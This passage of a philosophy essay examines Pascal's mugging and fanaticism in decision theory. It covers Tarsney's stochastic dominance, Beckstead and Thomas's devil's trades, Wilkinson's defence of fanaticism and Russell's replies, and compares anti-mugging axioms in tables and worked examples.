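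### Whether permission to refuse is enough

Under Tarsney's theory, Pascal is always permitted to pay when the offer has the higher expected value. Tarsney accepts this result because he thinks long shots are rationally optional and people object only to being required to take them. His theory therefore doesn't support the common view that paying is a mistake.

Optional choices can also add up to a bad result. Suppose Pascal's uncertainty is narrow enough that the theory permits him to refuse the mugger. It also permits him to swap his 10 livres for the promise, and then to sell the promise to a passer-by for 5 livres. Together, these two permitted trades cost him half his money.

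Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other. He would use stochastic dominance as a backup when expected values fail. This backup would rank the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, although neither has a definite expected value. It wouldn't stop Bostrom's Pascal from paying the mugger, because the expected values in his case are finite and favour paying.

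One could also combine dominance with an ordinary utility function. Any agent that maximizes expected utility will avoid dominated options, provided that utility always rises with total value. The function can also have an upper limit, which would decide the cases that dominance leaves open and prevent Pascal from making both trades. Tarsney allows for this and describes his results as a possible addition to standard decision theory for readers who don't accept dominance as the whole of rationality.

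Tarsney's University of Toronto page lists the latest version of *Exceeding Expectations* as *Expected Value, to a Point: Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty*, in *Noûs*. On the combined view, a ceiling on utility would give Pascal a definite reason to refuse, and background uncertainty would limit how cautious he could be about ordinary gambles. But the ceiling wouldn't justify refusing a gamble that dominates, so Pascal still has to pay Bostrom's mugger if he cares about everyone and his uncertainty about the world is wide enough.

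## What each axiom gives up

Defenders of anti-mugging axioms agree that Pascal should keep his wallet, and they look for a principle that allows it. Some philosophers instead defend fanaticism, the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is a payoff so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the certain good. On this view, Pascal may believe the mugger too readily, but that doesn't justify capping his utility or ignoring small probabilities. Although fanatics seldom claim that paying the mugger feels right, they argue that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to give up something even more plausible.

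### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with about a 2 in 10^22 chance of working, and you die that night.

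An agent who counts every year equally and maximizes expected utility makes all the trades, since each one multiplies the expected years by 9.99. But the puzzle does not depend on expected utility. Each trade seems good by itself, because it offers ten times as much life for a tiny reduction in the chance of getting it. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. (A relation is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.)

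In the general version, every theory that ranks uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is essentially fanaticism. A theory is timid if, however strictly one defines a "slight" reduction in probability, there is some payoff, and some slight reduction in the chance of getting it, that no increase in the payoff can outweigh. If a theory isn't timid, then for some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff can outweigh any slight reduction. A finite number of slight reductions leads from certainty to any probability above zero, so if the theory is also transitive, some payoff at that probability beats the original guarantee, which makes the theory reckless.

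### The price of each way out

If you reject transitivity, you can approve of every trade and still prefer God's ticket to the last one. The devil can then use you as a money pump by returning God's ticket in exchange for an hour of your happiness and starting again. You can avoid this by denying that the last ticket is better than God's without calling it worse. But then you have no reason to trade back, and you still die that night.

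Beckstead and Thomas illustrate what timidity gives up with a raffle that has a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that saving any number of lives with a probability of 0.099 would be no better than this raffle. Suppose an engineer alters the mechanism so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This seems a clear improvement. A second alteration raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such alterations, the raffle has a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Each alteration multiplies the lives saved in the likelier winning case by ten and saves one fewer life in the other, which has a probability of 0.001. The timid theorist has to deny that every alteration is an improvement or give up transitivity.

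Timid theories also recommend some long shots. In another of their cases, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but can't rule out that their ancestors forged them. Suppose an agent values happy lives by the formula used earlier, with a ceiling of one million, and the records imply 10^12 happy lives. If the records are true, a benefit worth a billion more lives adds only about a thousandth of a util. If they are false and the past contained nothing of value on balance, a benefit worth ten lives adds about 10 utils. The agent should therefore give up an almost certain benefit worth a billion lives for one worth ten that comes only if the records are forged, as long as the chance of forgery is above about 1 in 10,000.

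Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy the intuition against long shots in full generality, because it conflicts with three principles: preferences never run in a circle, minimal dominance holds, and any outcome can be made better or worse. Avoiding circles demands less than transitivity, so fewer opponents can avoid the conclusion by rejecting it. Tarsney also uses the argument to support a weak form of fanaticism.

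Recklessness also has an odd consequence, since it allows a gamble to be better than every prize it offers. Lin's St. Petersburg ticket was an example, and the same thing happens in reckless theories that don't use expected utility. Starting from any payoff, a reckless agent can find a second payoff such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than each of its prizes. The only further assumptions are transitivity and the principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good whatever happens.

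A reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite guarantee, because an infinite payoff is better than the finite ones that would already persuade it to gamble. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and won't stop unless they become completely certain that it will fail.

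A person who thinks a ceiling on utility is almost certainly correct may still be reckless. Suppose she and every moral theory she takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that she ranks one option at least as high as another whenever all the theories do, and strictly higher if at least one of them also ranks it strictly higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. As in the earlier example of averaging two views, one theory with unlimited utility is enough to remove the ceiling. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most probable. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result may count against using expected utility for uncertainty about values.

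### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

A ceiling on utility can make a choice depend on people no one can affect anymore, such as the nine million people in the forgotten civilization described earlier. Beckstead and Thomas use this problem to argue for accepting the devil's trades.

Suppose you can choose between a project that creates nine happy lives with probability 0.999 and one that creates one happy life with probability 0.001, and each would succeed exactly when the other would fail. The first project is plainly better. Now suppose a distant galaxy will contain one happy life if and only if the first project would succeed. Counting everyone, you are choosing between ten lives with probability 0.999 and one life for certain. This is the devil's first trade, with lives in place of years. If the distant galaxy makes no difference to what you should do, you must accept the trade, and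 similar cases require you to accept all the later ones.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020; published in *Ethics* in 2022) makes a broader case along these lines. He argues that opponents of fanaticism must turn down attractive trades, and must either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He also argues that their rankings depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt, and that they often fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

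The Egyptian example comes from an older objection to the view that a population's average happiness is what matters. On that view, whether a policy that adds people is good can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. An opponent of fanaticism could respond by insisting that a known number of past lives never affects a choice. Wilkinson's last charge targets this response, and Russell (2023) analyses it in detail in *On two arguments for fanaticism*.

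Wilkinson sets the case in the ancient Indus Valley because archaeologists know even less about it than about ancient Egypt. Suppose an agent prefers saving one life for certain to a long shot at saving a vast number. By Tarsney's results on background uncertainty, if the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains, the long shot stochastically dominates the certain option, so the agent must take it. Years of research could remove that uncertainty. But the agent holds that known past lives make no difference, so it would not prefer the long shot whatever the research found. It therefore prefers the long shot now, knowing that it would not if it learned more. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

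The valley is only an illustration, because far too few people could have lived there to create enough uncertainty for a long shot as remote as the mugger's. Uncertainty about distant galaxies could easily be great enough.

### When the same principles count against fanaticism

Russell accepts that these arguments look strong, but shows that the general principles behind them contradict fanaticism. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better.

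Russell's counterexample adds a separate bonus coin to the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes. If the game's first heads comes on toss n, lottery W creates 2^n lives. Lottery X creates one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice W's total if it lands tails. Lottery Y swaps X's two outcomes.

| Lives created | Bonus heads, n = 1 | Bonus heads, n = 2 | Bonus heads, n = 3 | Bonus tails, n = 1 | Bonus tails, n = 2 | Bonus tails, n = 3 |
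|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W in two places | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

W creates 2, 4 or 8 lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. X and Y each create 1, 3 or 7 lives, and so on, with the same probabilities. W therefore stochastically dominates both. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives in every case, so separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true if only the number of lives matters.

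Beckstead and Thomas anticipated that separability might have exceptions, and they object only to the dramatic violations that timidity brings. A version of separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent with dominance and still supports fanaticism. But the reason for believing the restricted version is that faraway events shouldn't matter, and that supports the unrestricted version equally well. Russell leaves open whether anything about finite gambles could justify the restriction.

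His analysis also suggests that a defender of bounded utility can avoid any dependence on ancient Egypt by giving each region its own ceiling and adding the results. Suppose the earlier formula, with its ceiling of one million, applies separately to our galaxy and to another. Saving a million people here for certain then beats an even chance of saving three million, however many people live elsewhere. But the total now depends on where people live. Two million happy lives in one galaxy have a utility of about 667,000, while a million in each have a utility of one million. Moving half the population to an empty galaxy would therefore make the world 50% better, even if nobody's life changed.

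Wilkinson's argument depends on a reflection principle: if you know that one option won't be better than another whatever you learn, then it isn't better now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. The two tickets that were a problem for Savage's seventh axiom show why. If every prize on ticket B is raised by a dollar, B stochastically dominates A, so B is better. But A is still better than any prize B could pay, so by the reflection principle B can't be better than A. Fanatics must accept that such tickets are possible, so they can't use the reflection principle to criticize their opponents.

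The reflection principle is also doubtful for a reason unrelated to large numbers. Suppose neither a hike nor a play is better than the other, and adding a sticker to the hike doesn't make it better than the play. One gamble gives you the hike and a sticker on heads and the play on tails. Another gives you the play on heads and the hike on tails. The first gamble is better, since it offers the same chances of the hike and the play, plus a chance of a sticker. But once you know how the coin landed, neither gamble is better.

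A reflection principle restricted to finitely many possible discoveries doesn't contradict fanaticism. Russell proves that this principle implies fanaticism about either gains or losses when combined with stochastic dominance, the irrelevance of known background lives and some weaker assumptions. For example, suppose an agent values n happy lives at −2^(−n). Adding background lives multiplies all its expected utilities by the same factor, so its rankings don't change, and a mugger can never promise it more than one util. But if the agent counts miserable lives as negative values of n, each one makes the total twice as bad. The agent would then accept one miserable life for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of twenty, and a mugger could take everything it has by making threats instead of promises.

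Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he calls all the consistent views "very strange". His results weaken the case for fanaticism without refuting it. Fanatics can no longer claim that only their opponents let distant events matter or fail to anticipate what they will learn.

### What each axiom refuses

The devil's trades show how differently the axioms work. Suppose God confirms that every ticket has exactly the chance the devil states. An agent that uses the same formula with a utility ceiling of a million years makes nine trades, which leaves it with a 99.1 percent chance of a billion years. It refuses the tenth because more years would be worth too little to justify the extra risk.

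An agent that counts every year equally but ignores probabilities below one in a trillion goes much further. It stops after 27,617 trades, with only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the night, because the next trade would take that chance below its threshold. Beckstead and Thomas make the same complaint about tail discounting. They argue that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it.

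The table compares the axioms more generally.

| Axiom | What it constrains | Trade or premise it rejects | Muggings it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Mugging Axiom | Probability times utility, for each state of knowledge | The premise that this product may be unlimited across events | Any single finite offer, if the bound is high enough |
| Family requirement | The same product, across claims that differ only in a number | The premise that a claim can stay equally credible as its number grows | Offers worth less than the bound, and offers with evidence that keeps pace with the payoff |
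| Balance requirement | The priors of opposite claims | The premise that a huge gain can start out more probable than the matching loss | Any mugger whose word counts as slight evidence |
| Decay requirement | The probability of a bare promise | The premise that huge promises are nearly as credible as modest ones | Muggers with strong evidence and, for the leverage penalty, promises of goods other than people's fates |
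| Complexity limit | Utility, relative to the length of an outcome's description | Trades for vast numbers of similar goods | Muggers whose victim has a high limit |
| Ceiling on utility | Utility | Trades for a larger payoff near the ceiling | Credible enough promises, and threats to a whole universe if the ceiling is high |
| Small-probability discounting | The rule of choice | Trades that take the probability below the threshold | Large promises with a probability above the threshold |
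| Stochastic dominance alone | The rule of choice | The premise that the theory must rank every pair of options | Offers that dominate because the agent is very uncertain about the world; it also permits paying whenever expected value favours it |

The account of the devil's trades leaves out balance and decay because they don't reject any trade whose odds are known. Both can justify keeping God's ticket if the agent has only the devil's word. For example, if C in the decay requirement is a tenth of a happy day, the devil's first promise is worth at most that much, while God's ticket is worth a year. But once God confirms the odds, an agent that obeys either requirement and counts every year equally makes all 50,000 trades.

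The Anti-Mugging Axiom doesn't prevent this either, because the last ticket is worth about 2 × 10^49,978 expected years, which is finite. The family requirement forbids it, because the expected years grow without limit as the number of trades rises. But an agent that values every year equally can comply only by refusing to believe God.

### Whether guaranteed odds matter

Defenders of dogmatism concede that it avoids the puzzle without solving it, and a critic can say the same of balance. Neither explains which trade is bad, or why a sequence of good trades can lead to a bad result. Tiny probabilities are also easy to produce. The chance that 72 fair coins all land heads is about 2 in 10^22, the same as the chance that the devil's last ticket will work. Since coin tosses can produce a probability this small, the decay requirement can only rule out believing that the prize is real.

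A defender can reply that the mugger only makes a claim and never supplies guaranteed odds, so whether to believe him is a question about evidence. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that doubts of this kind may explain much of the resistance to recklessness. When somebody describes enormous stakes and a tiny probability, people wonder whether they are being tricked or are hallucinating. If the example excluded those possibilities, reckless behaviour might be reasonable.

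This suggests a combined position, in which an agent follows the decay requirement for unsupported claims and is a fanatic about known odds. The agent would make every one of the devil's trades if God confirmed them, but would keep its wallet if a stranger merely promised the same payoffs. It gives up neither transitivity nor any trade that looks good. However, the decay requirement still needs an independent justification, and the agent has to accept the strange preferences that fanaticism implies about gambles like Lin's.

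Many people will still feel that it is a mistake to swap a guaranteed year for a 2 in 10^22 chance of anything, even with God's assurance. It is unclear how much weight this feeling deserves. *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Wilkinson's paper, describes a study in which jurors who saw fingerprint evidence were as likely to convict when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. People who can't feel the difference between those risks may also misjudge the devil's last ticket. But the case for his trades has the same weakness, since nobody has a reliable feeling for how much better 10^30,001 years would be than 10^30,000.

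Guaranteed odds would matter less if an agent that followed the decay requirement could never come to accept them. That is probably true of a promise of 3^^^3 years, but not of the devil's last ticket. With C at a tenth of a day, the agent would need about 166,000 bits of evidence to raise its probability of getting 10^50,000 years from its prior to 2 in 10^22. Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain more than that many bits every second. Little of what people see distinguishes so sharply between hypotheses, but receiving that much evidence is possible in principle. If the agent did receive it, the decay requirement would give it no reason to refuse the trade.
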